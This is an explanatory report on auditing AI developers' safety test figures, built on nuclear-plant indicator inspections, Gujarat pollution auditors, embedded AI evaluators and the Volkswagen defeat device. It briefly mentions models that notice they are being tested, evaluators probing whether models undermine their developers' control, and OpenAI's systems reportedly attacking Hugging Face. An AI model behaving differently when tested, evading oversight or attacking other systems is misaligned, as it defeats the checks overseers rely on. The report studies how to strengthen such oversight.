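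The objection is right that software can record a lot, but the AI company still controls the record. Even a detailed log is easier to forge than it seems, because a language model can write 20 convincing refusals in a few seconds to replace 20 dangerous answers. Peach Bottom's records are hard to fake because the grid operator and the NRC hold some of them.

Being able to rerun the test is an advantage, though, because the regulator doesn't have to trust the developer's log. Suppose the model gave 30 dangerous answers out of 500 and the developer altered the log to show 10. A regulator that reran the test on the same model with the same settings could expect about 30, and would very probably get between 20 and 40.

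To rerun a safety test, a regulator needs the model that was tested. Developers replace their models often, so they should have to keep both the logs and the tested model, with its settings and safeguards, for as long as a regulator might question the figure.

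## Inspecting the records behind a reported figure

Stored logs help only if somebody compares them with the published figure. Until mid-2026, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, carried out yearly verification inspections at US reactors, in which it checked reported figures against the underlying records. The instructions for these inspections are detailed enough to adapt for AI.

### The yearly check of reactor figures

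In 2025, NRC inspectors followed Inspection Procedure 71151, which covered 17 indicators. They checked all the data behind an indicator when a licensee first reported it. In later years they checked a sample of the data reported since their last inspection.

| Area | Indicators | Records that inspectors compared with the reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns and power changes | 3 | Event reports, operating logs, hours the reactor ran |
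| Failures of safety functions | 1 | Event reports filed under the rule on such failures |
| Backup power and cooling equipment | 5 | Repair and engineering records, hours out of service |
| Damaged fuel and coolant leaks | 2 | Chemistry samples, daily leak measurements |
| Emergency preparedness | 3 | Drill and attendance records, repairs to emergency facilities |
| Radiation | 2 | Workers' recorded doses, annual reports on releases |
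| Security equipment | 1 | Records listed in separate security guidance |

For radiation doses, inspectors started with the raw records. They picked at least ten visits to a controlled area in which a worker had received more than 100 millirem, and checked whether the work permit allowed the dose. An unplanned dose above 100 millirem should have appeared in the indicator. Starting with the records can reveal an event that the licensee left out, which rechecking reported events can't do.

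The check took 19 to 23 hours a year at a site with one reactor, or a little over an hour per indicator. At a site with two reactors it took 25 to 31 hours, less than 2 percent of the roughly 2,000 hours a year that the NRC estimated for routine inspection there. The agency had halved its time estimate for checking the indicators in 2016, noting that the lower figure was closer to what inspectors actually spent.

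### A missing fourth shutdown

Suppose that a reactor ran for 7,900 hours in the past year and its licensee reported three unplanned shutdowns. The formula is in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), the industry's reporting guide, usually known as NEI 99-02:

indicator = unplanned shutdowns × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran

Three shutdowns give a figure of 2.7. The inspector then finds four event reports for the year, and the corrected figure is 3.5. That is above the guide's first threshold of 3.0, so the plant should have been rated white instead of green.

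A fourth shutdown always turns a reactor white, because even one that ran for all 8,760 hours of the year would score 3.2. With three shutdowns, the result depends on the hours. A reactor that ran for 6,800 hours scores 3.1 and turns white, but if its licensee reports 7,000 hours, it scores 3.0 and stays green. Inspectors therefore had to check the hours as well as the shutdowns.

A licensee can usually correct an error in its next quarterly report. If the error hid the fact that a figure had crossed a threshold, the licensee should send the correction as soon as practical and may also have broken its legal duty to give the NRC accurate information.

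### Who decides what counts

The licensee might reply that it left out the fourth shutdown because that shutdown was planned. Under the guide, a shutdown is unplanned unless it was an intentional part of a planned operation or test, which leaves room for argument. The industry was still proposing clarifications to this indicator at a meeting in September 2024, according to slides on the NRC's website.

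The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, writes the guide jointly with the regulator and publishes it, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. The guide's eighth revision has applied since January 2025.

If an inspector and a licensee can't agree on what the guide means, the licensee can submit a "frequently asked question". A working group of NRC staff and industry representatives discusses it at a public meeting. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program*, an NRC division director decides if the group can't agree. Many of these questions concern a single event at one plant, but approved answers become part of the guide for everyone. If the licensee doesn't submit a question, the inspector treats the figure as a discrepancy (a difference between what the licensee reported and what the rules required) and considers enforcement.

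The industry thus helps write the rules but doesn't make the final decisions about them. In July 2025, for example, the NRC staff settled a dispute over an event at the Turkey Point plant by concluding that it did count.

Some rulings depend on fine distinctions. When a mass of small fish blocked the water intake at Point Beach, on Lake Michigan, one reactor dropped from 100 to 79 percent power. This didn't count as an unplanned power change, because the staff had expected fish that season and had a procedure for low water. In July 2006 jellyfish forced a reactor at Calvert Cliffs down to 40 percent, which did count because the plant had no specific procedure for watching for jellyfish and acting before they arrived. The ruling gave the Calvert Cliffs licensee a good reason to write one, but someone comparing the two plants' figures couldn't have told that fish and jellyfish were involved.

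A dispute at the River Bend plant involved a choice closer to those an AI developer makes. The indicator for coolant leaks uses the highest value in each month. River Bend's equipment calculated a value every hour, but the licensee used only two a day, and the NRC's inspector wanted it to use all of them. The licensee won because each value was an average over the previous 24 hours. If they had been separate measurements, ignoring 22 a day would have made it much easier to miss the month's highest.

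The guide's 2013 revision let a licensee with "reasonable confidence" in its position leave a disputed event out of its figures until the working group ruled. A plant could therefore stay green for months because its licensee expected to win the dispute. A stricter rule would count the event first and remove it later if the licensee won.

### When the NRC stops trusting a figure

The NRC has a separate procedure, number 71150, for figures it can't rely on. It updated the procedure in *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026). The procedure applies when a licensee doesn't submit its data, when correcting an error would move an indicator across a threshold, or when a licensee repeatedly fails to resolve discrepancies within a year. The NRC tries to settle the matter with the licensee first.

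If that fails, the NRC writes to the licensee and changes the indicator on its public website to grey with a "D", for "discrepant". If practical, it then collects the data itself, which can mean going through every relevant record. Otherwise, inspectors look more closely at the part of the plant the indicator was supposed to cover. The mark stays until the licensee has fixed the cause of the errors and the NRC has confirmed that the licensee can report accurately.

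In the shutdown example, the indicator turns white if the licensee accepts the correction, and could turn grey if the licensee refuses to fix its figure. The NRC doesn't have to prove that anyone lied before it applies the grey mark, so it can quickly warn the public not to rely on the old colour in the meantime.

### How many records to check

An inspector with an hour per indicator can't read everything, so the size of the sample matters. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

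1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the records are false, checking 10 at random gives a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false record, and checking 59 gives a 95 percent chance. If only 1 percent are false, a 95 percent chance requires checking 299. These numbers assume a large set of records. In a set of 100 with five false ones, checking 45 is enough for a 95 percent chance.

The radiation check also had a minimum sample of ten. If 5 percent of the doses had violated the work permit, an inspector who looked at ten would have had a 60 percent chance of finding no violations. Repeating the check every year for five years would raise the chance of finding at least one violation to 92 percent, provided the problem continued and the inspector chose at random each time.

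The inspector also has to recognise a false record. An inspector who recognises only half of the false records examined has a 78 percent chance of catching at least one in a sample of 59, and needs 119 records to bring that chance back to 95 percent. Sampling reported shutdowns cannot reveal a shutdown that the licensee left out.

### The end of the yearly check

In February 2026 the NRC staff recommended retiring Procedure 71151. They wrote that it had led to very few violations or findings, most of which concerned how licensees validated and reported data, and that very few errors had moved an indicator across a threshold and changed the NRC's response. Inspectors had also told the staff that the check took more time than its importance for safety justified. The NRC's Commissioners approved the recommendation in March as part of the wider cut in inspection hours.

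New instructions took effect on 1 July. Under the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), inspectors check the indicators for reactor safety when an event at the plant, such as a sudden drop in power or a growing leak, may affect them. They check the figures for emergency preparedness, radiation and security during their inspections of those subjects.

Resident inspectors, who are stationed at each plant, do much of this work. They read the control-room logs several times a week and compare them with the instrument readings. They also attend the licensee's meetings and tour the plant, looking for problems such as damaged or altered equipment. A resident inspector will almost certainly know about an unplanned shutdown long before the licensee reports the quarter's figures.

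Checks triggered by an event are less suited to errors that build up unnoticed. For example, nothing that happens at the plant will draw attention to an inflated estimate of how often its backup pumps started. Under the old procedure, inspectors compared such estimates with test results. The new arrangement is also harder for outsiders to follow, because inspectors don't have to describe routine plant-status work in their published reports.

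### Why inspectors found so few errors

The staff took the small number of violations as a sign that the yearly check was no longer worth the time. That inference is sound if licensees were reporting accurately for reasons other than the check, and there is some evidence that they were. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics*, inspectors in 2012 found only one error nationwide that had hidden a crossed threshold. The error concerned failures of safety functions at the Robinson plant, and the crossing fell outside the four quarters that the NRC was assessing.

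But the check itself may have kept the errors rare. Licensees knew that an inspector would come every year, and some may have been more careful as a result. In Norway, importers broke the rules less often if the environmental agency had audited them the year before, though importers have far fewer people watching them than nuclear plants do. If deterrence explains the low count, errors could slowly become more common now that the yearly visits have ended.

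Inspectors may also have missed things. In a survey of NRC staff for the 2012 assessment, many respondents wrote that licensees could "manage" the indicators to make them reveal less about declining performance. This is only opinion, and about two-thirds of respondents still considered the indicators an objective sign of decline.

A company can improve a reported figure without falsifying any records. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001) counted a reduction in reactor power of more than 20 percent as unplanned if operators began it within 72 hours of discovering the problem. A licensee could therefore keep its count down by waiting more than 72 hours, even if acting sooner would have been safer. An inspector who checked the recorded times would find them correct. In its 2025 procedure, the NRC told inspectors to report cases in which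 following the guideline had led to less safe actions.

For shutdowns, accurate reporting is the most likely explanation, because the event reports and the resident inspectors make an omission hard to hide. For drills and backup equipment, the low count is weak evidence either way. The NRC could have learned more by keeping the yearly check at some randomly chosen plants and ending it at the others. It ended the check everywhere on the same day, so if inspectors now find fewer errors, that could be because they are looking less.

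### The fall in bad indicators

The 86 percent fall in indicators worse than green raises the same doubt, and can look suspicious because the number of shutdowns only halved. Thresholds produce this kind of gap even when everyone is honest.

Suppose the average reactor went from one unplanned shutdown a year to one every two years, and that shutdowns happen independently. The share of reactors with four or more in a year would fall from about 1.9 percent to 0.2 percent, a drop of about 91 percent. The threshold for shutdowns was already 3.0 in 2001, so the NRC didn't produce the improvement by loosening it. NRC staff credit plant changes that reduced risk, better maintenance and additional equipment.

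Still, the 86 percent figure is imperfect. The NRC had replaced several of the original indicators by 2007, so its comparison of 2000–2014 with 2015–2024 covers different sets of indicators. The staff also note that every indicator worse than green in the past ten years involved a sudden upset at a plant, such as a shutdown. All the bad results therefore came from events that are hard to hide, and apparently none came from drills or other areas where licensees mostly keep the records themselves. An occasional full check would help to show whether licensees were excellent in those areas for ten years or whether those figures are easier to make look good.

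### A proposal to drop a disputed indicator

The nuclear industry also wants fewer indicators. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) proposes on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute dropping the indicator for shutdowns with complications, such as trouble with the normal cooling system. Four of the eight questions that licensees had submitted since 2022 were about this indicator. Riti argues that it adds nothing, because the main indicator already counts these shutdowns and the NRC inspects every unplanned shutdown.

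The indicator does have problems, since its threshold doesn't come from a model of reactor risk and its criteria fit badly with newer reactors whose safety systems work without pumps. But eight questions in about four years is not many. Licensees can also dispute an indicator because they dislike its results, not only because its rules are unclear. The working group's earlier rulings went both ways, finding that a shutdown at Wolf Creek was complicated and that one at Robinson was not.

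The main indicator also misses some problems. A reactor with two complicated shutdowns in 7,900 hours scores 1.8 on it and stays green. On the disputed indicator, two complicated shutdowns in a year turn the reactor white and bring extra inspection. Without the disputed indicator, the NRC would still look into both shutdowns, but any stronger response would depend on what the inspectors concluded. Clearer criteria for the disputed indicator would deal with most of the complaints and keep the extra inspection automatic.

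### A draft inspection of an AI developer's test records

The same approach could work for the developer that reported usable answers to 10 of 500 dangerous requests, or 2 percent. The steps below adapt the NRC's procedures as they stood in 2025.

1. **Write the counting rules first.** The regulator and the developers agree on a guide that defines a usable answer, the model and safeguards to test, and the runs that count. The regulator settles disputes and publishes its rulings. Until it rules, the developer reports the worse figure.
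2. **List every run.** The inspector starts with the computing records, before looking at the developer's report. For each test run, the developer shows either that it went into the 2 percent or why the rules allowed it to be left out.
3. **Identify the model.** The inspector compares the fingerprints of the tested model, its filters and its standing instructions with those of the version that customers use.
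4. **Check the first figure in full.** New graders mark all 500 answers without seeing the original marks. At two minutes an answer, this takes one grader about 17 hours, slightly less than the yearly check at a site with one reactor.
5. **Sample later figures.** The inspector re-marks every answer that the developer counted as dangerous and a random sample of the 490 it counted as harmless. If 20 of those were really dangerous, the true rate would be 6 percent, and a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 93 percent of the time. Finding one is a reason to re-mark the rest.
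6. **Repeat part of the test.** The inspector runs some of the requests again on the stored model and compares the rate of dangerous answers with the original.
7. **Correct the figure in public.** If the error is large or the developer keeps making mistakes, the regulator marks the figure as unreliable on its website. It then runs the test itself until the developer can report accurately.

The regulator could inspect a developer's records after each new model, major update or serious incident. It could also make a few random inspections, so that developers can't rule out an inspection at other times.

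An AI regulator with access to the model should be able to run the test itself more easily than the NRC can collect missing data, but most of the other steps are harder.

The list of runs is the weakest part of the inspection because it comes mostly from the developer and a test this small barely shows up in the computing records. An employee could probably defeat the whole inspection by running the test on an unlogged machine and not reporting a bad result.

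Counting shutdowns takes little expertise, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a biological weapon takes a specialist, and even honest specialists can disagree. If two of them disagree about 5 percent of the answers, that is 25, and the developer's figure depends on only ten. The regulator would need to publish the rate of disagreement next to the result, and shouldn't treat a small difference from the developer's figure as evidence of misreporting.

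The draft also needs a definition of a large error. At a reactor, an error is major if correcting it moves an indicator across a threshold, but the AI laws now in force set no such thresholds. The regulator could instead ask whether the correct figure would have changed a decision under the developer's safety framework. But this would give developers a reason to write frameworks in which few figures affect decisions.

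Even a perfect inspection would confirm only that the test records support the 2 percent figure. It wouldn't show whether the model behaves the same way with customers.

A new AI regulator should be slow to copy the NRC's 2026 changes. The NRC can wait for events because its inspectors are at the plant when they happen, and because it has 25 years of past results. An AI regulator with nobody inside the company would usually learn about an event from the developer, whose reporting it is trying to check. It would do better to start by fully checking every figure, and cut back only after several years of finding few problems.

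## Giving outside auditors access and keeping them independent

A regulator with no staff inside a company can require the company to hire an outside auditor. Gujarat, a state in western India, required this of its more polluting factories. Each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its emissions, and the firms' reports were badly wrong.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the old rules. For the other 233, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

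1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so no money came from the plant.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules in Gujarat, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent, so the auditors had missed at least 52 of every 59 violators. The repeat measurements showed that the clustering came from false readings, whereas a similar cluster of waiting times in English emergency departments came mostly from faster treatment.

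Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

The reason is fairly simple. An auditor profits from a false report when

value of the client's future business > chance of detection × cost of detection

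Random assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor gains from a false report, while repeat measurements and pay for accuracy increase what it loses. Audit firms that worked both with and without these rules reported more truthfully with them, so the earlier false reporting wasn't just the work of a few dishonest firms.

The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so it can't show which mattered most or whether any would work alone. The fixed fee was also high enough to pay for careful measurement, which may have helped.

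### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which means sending requests to a model and reading its answers. There are too many possible requests to try them all, so even an honest auditor who finds no dangerous answers may have missed the wording that produces them. White-box access, meaning access to the model's internal numbers, lets an auditor search for that wording much more efficiently, or retrain the model briefly to see whether it knows things it normally refuses to say. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

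Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In 2026, OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing just before release could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases.

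The table matches each kind of access to the ways a developer's figure can mislead.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Send requests as any customer can | A model that behaves worse with customers than in the official test |
| The model itself | Turn off safeguards, read its private reasoning, examine or retrain it | A test setup that hid what the model can do, or a model that noticed the test |
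| Records | Read test logs, training data and earlier results | Honest errors, unreported runs, training on the test questions, and falsification if the true logs survive |
| Staff | Ask questions in private | Runs that nobody logged, and whether someone knew the figure was wrong |

These kinds of access aren't cumulative, because an auditor with the deepest access can still miss what a customer would see. Suppose the developer that reported 2 percent dangerous answers weakened its filters after launch. An auditor who spent months with its test logs could confirm the 2 percent and never learn about the change, while one with an ordinary account might notice it in an afternoon.

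Access to records and staff can also begin with a list of questions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR sent the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A checklist depends on honest answers, but it creates a record of what the company said.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of audit depth, called "AI Assurance Levels". They run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. An "audit" could mean any of the four, so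 a regulator that accepts an audited figure should know which level the auditor reached.

### Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on those terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially.

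Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic did so and whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

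OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own topic and terms. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

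Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its assessment of OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of past test transcripts, which could help them spot tests set up to give favourable results. But OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

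Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

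Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much the details of an agreement can affect what an auditor publishes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had dropped a test with bad results, Apollo would have to find the evidence elsewhere or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

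This is still better than the terms OpenAI described a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Its sample contracts required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, and to keep even the outputs of unreleased models confidential.

Government testers don't depend on developers for money. OpenAI works with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both publicly funded. But no British law lets the UK institute demand access to a model, so the institute relies on developers to agree.

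Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The developer doesn't choose these experts and can be fined for refusing access.

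| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government, but developers must agree to testing | The law, and the Office for outside experts |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee but gets free use of models | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing | Taxpayers | Public funds |
| Scope | Broad, though Anthropic can decline requests | A set topic for each assessor | Whatever the developer agrees to | Compliance with the law and systemic risks |
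| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions | The assessors, subject to redactions and further limits | The institute, within its agreements | The Office, which must protect trade secrets |

METR and Transluce refuse fees, which avoids the most obvious fault of the old Gujarat system, in which plants paid their own auditors. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators in 2025 and said that payment never depended on the results. Payment can still influence an evaluator without that condition. Gujarat plants didn't need to make payment depend on the results, because auditors knew that the plant would choose the next year's auditor.

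The need for future access can have the same effect on an evaluator that takes no fee. METR can't do this kind of work if developers stop inviting it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR also has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

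Goodfire's role looks the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work, but a regulator shouldn't count it as independent confirmation of a safety figure.

### What published reviews have found

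The best evidence that these evaluators provide real scrutiny is that they have publicly disagreed with the companies that gave them access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It later updated the review in response to changes Anthropic planned to make.

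Anthropic's next risk report, in August, led to a disagreement about wording. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version METR read was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

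Nobody had falsified anything, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers couldn't tell from the public sentence how close the figure was, and an inspector who compared that sentence only with the central estimate would have passed it. METR found the problem because it could read the reasoning and uncertainty behind the figure.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

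Even deep access didn't produce a precise answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. If a legal threshold had been set at two times, the auditors couldn't have told the regulator with any confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it.

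METR also worked only from records and interviews in that assessment. It neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

Other reviews have changed the tests themselves. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Outside reviewers recommended changes to this retraining. OpenAI published a list of the changes it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the experiment, so reviewing the method was a sensible use of the reviewers' time.

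Government testers have found faults too. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that attackers could combine to take over a user's session about half the time. The company fixed them within one business day.

The companies agreed to all of these reviews, and a developer with something to hide is less likely to invite METR. The reviews therefore can't show how common misleading figures are.

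### Security, trade secrets and speed

Developers worry that every outsider with access gives spies and criminals another target. The concern is reasonable, as two attacks on METR show. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key in March 2026 and used up a large amount of its credit for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case.

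The usual answer to concerns about leaks is to have auditors examine the data at the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both give evaluators company devices and space on site, so confidential material can stay there. Giving six more people access also adds little risk when a great many employees already have similar access. The argument for refusing access is stronger for a model's complete weights, which a thief could copy and use, than for its test logs.

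Trade secrets are harder to deal with because an auditor's job is to tell other people what it finds. METR could publish the main conclusions of its October assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions can be defended on safety as well as commercial grounds, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could worsen the race that the audit is supposed to help control.

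This arrangement requires readers to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but a limited one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to speak of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI, because there are no settled methods to audit against. Accountants can keep a client's books private because everyone broadly agrees how to read them. AI researchers don't yet agree on what would show that a model is safe, and other experts can't correct an auditor's reasoning if they can't see the evidence.

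A regulator could reduce the problem by receiving the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review. Auditors can also list what they had to leave out. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

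The third objection is that audits can delay a launch. A delay costs money and may let a competitor get ahead, so developers are tempted to keep audits short. In *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*, TechCrunch reported that METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 than with the earlier o1, and that METR thought more effort would produce higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A rushed audit of dangerous abilities can be as misleading as one with a poor test setup.

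An eleven-week review that starts at one model launch could also finish after the next. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart. Embedded evaluators partly solve this because they can follow a model through training instead of starting from scratch a week before release. Routine checks, such as re-marking 500 answers, take only a few days and needn't cause delays.

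### Evaluators and bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. The two jobs look alike day to day, since both sets of outsiders work on site, read internal documents and learn which employees to ask.

Government inspectors keep their authority when a company objects. A US national bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. The examiners have a legal right to inspect all of its affairs and can question its staff under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants also have a regulator's powers behind them. METR, by contrast, has an agreement with Anthropic, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

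METR can speak more freely than a bank examiner, whose ratings of banks are confidential. It publishes its conclusions and can complain in public if Anthropic obstructs it. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, which is now a listed company with investors to reassure. But the threat of embarrassment is less effective when the stakes are high, because a developer that expected a truly damaging finding might prefer a week of bad headlines about a cancelled audit.

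Only a law can close that gap, but requiring audits won't be enough. If developers can freely choose and pay the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, the state will have the same system that failed in Gujarat. Illinois could instead charge developers a fee, pay the auditors from a central fund and assign them itself. Staff who speak to the auditors would also need protection from retaliation.

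Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat because there are so few qualified evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that annoyed a developer one year would probably be assigned to the same developer again soon, though the developer could no longer replace it with a friendlier one.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest of the four changes to copy. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney's emissions with a probe. When auditors mark a model's answers, the regulator could have a second team mark them again without seeing the first marks, and pay the auditors more when the two sets agree. But it has no similar check on an auditor's judgement that catastrophic risk is low, and that judgement could be wrong for years before anyone found out.

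## Testing products in use after the Volkswagen case

Repeating a test won't expose a false reading if the product behaves differently during tests than in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, so a regulator could have repeated the official test for years and kept getting the same reassuring result. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the US. On the road, some released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help form smog.

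### How the cars recognised a test

In an official emissions test, the car stands still with its wheels turning on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. A fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars fairly but makes the test easy to recognise.

Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the software in the engine's control computer for *How They Did It*. The supplier Bosch wrote the code, and carmakers adjusted its settings for each model. Volkswagen's version treated the car as being in a test by default. It tracked the distance travelled and the time elapsed, and compared them with stored upper and lower limits around the distance-time curve of each official test. Once the car had strayed outside every stored pair of limits (seven in one version, ten in later ones), the software treated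 it as being on a real road.

Three of the later pairs were much looser, so for those the software also monitored the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned when a car is tested on rollers. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second, the software ruled out a test. The software also checked temperatures and air pressure when the engine started, but almost any ordinary journey met those conditions.

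After ruling out a test, the computer switched to a second group of settings, which changed the fuel injection and could reduce how much exhaust gas the engine took back in. Recirculating exhaust gas cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the law required 120,000.

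The researchers then searched 926 versions of the control software, most of them from Volkswagen's repair portal, and found a possible defeat device in 406. These figures count software versions, not car models. The researchers also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a test.

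General Motors had done something similar before Volkswagen. In the early 1990s it sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and official tests took place with it off. The company paid $11 million and had to recall the cars.

### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in ordinary American driving. European researchers had already found that diesels on the road exceeded their limits by four to seven times on average. The university's team rented two cars, borrowed a third from a private owner and checked all three for faults (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

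The team put portable measuring equipment in each car and drove five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the standard test at a Californian government laboratory. The report calls the cars A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

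| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US standard | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
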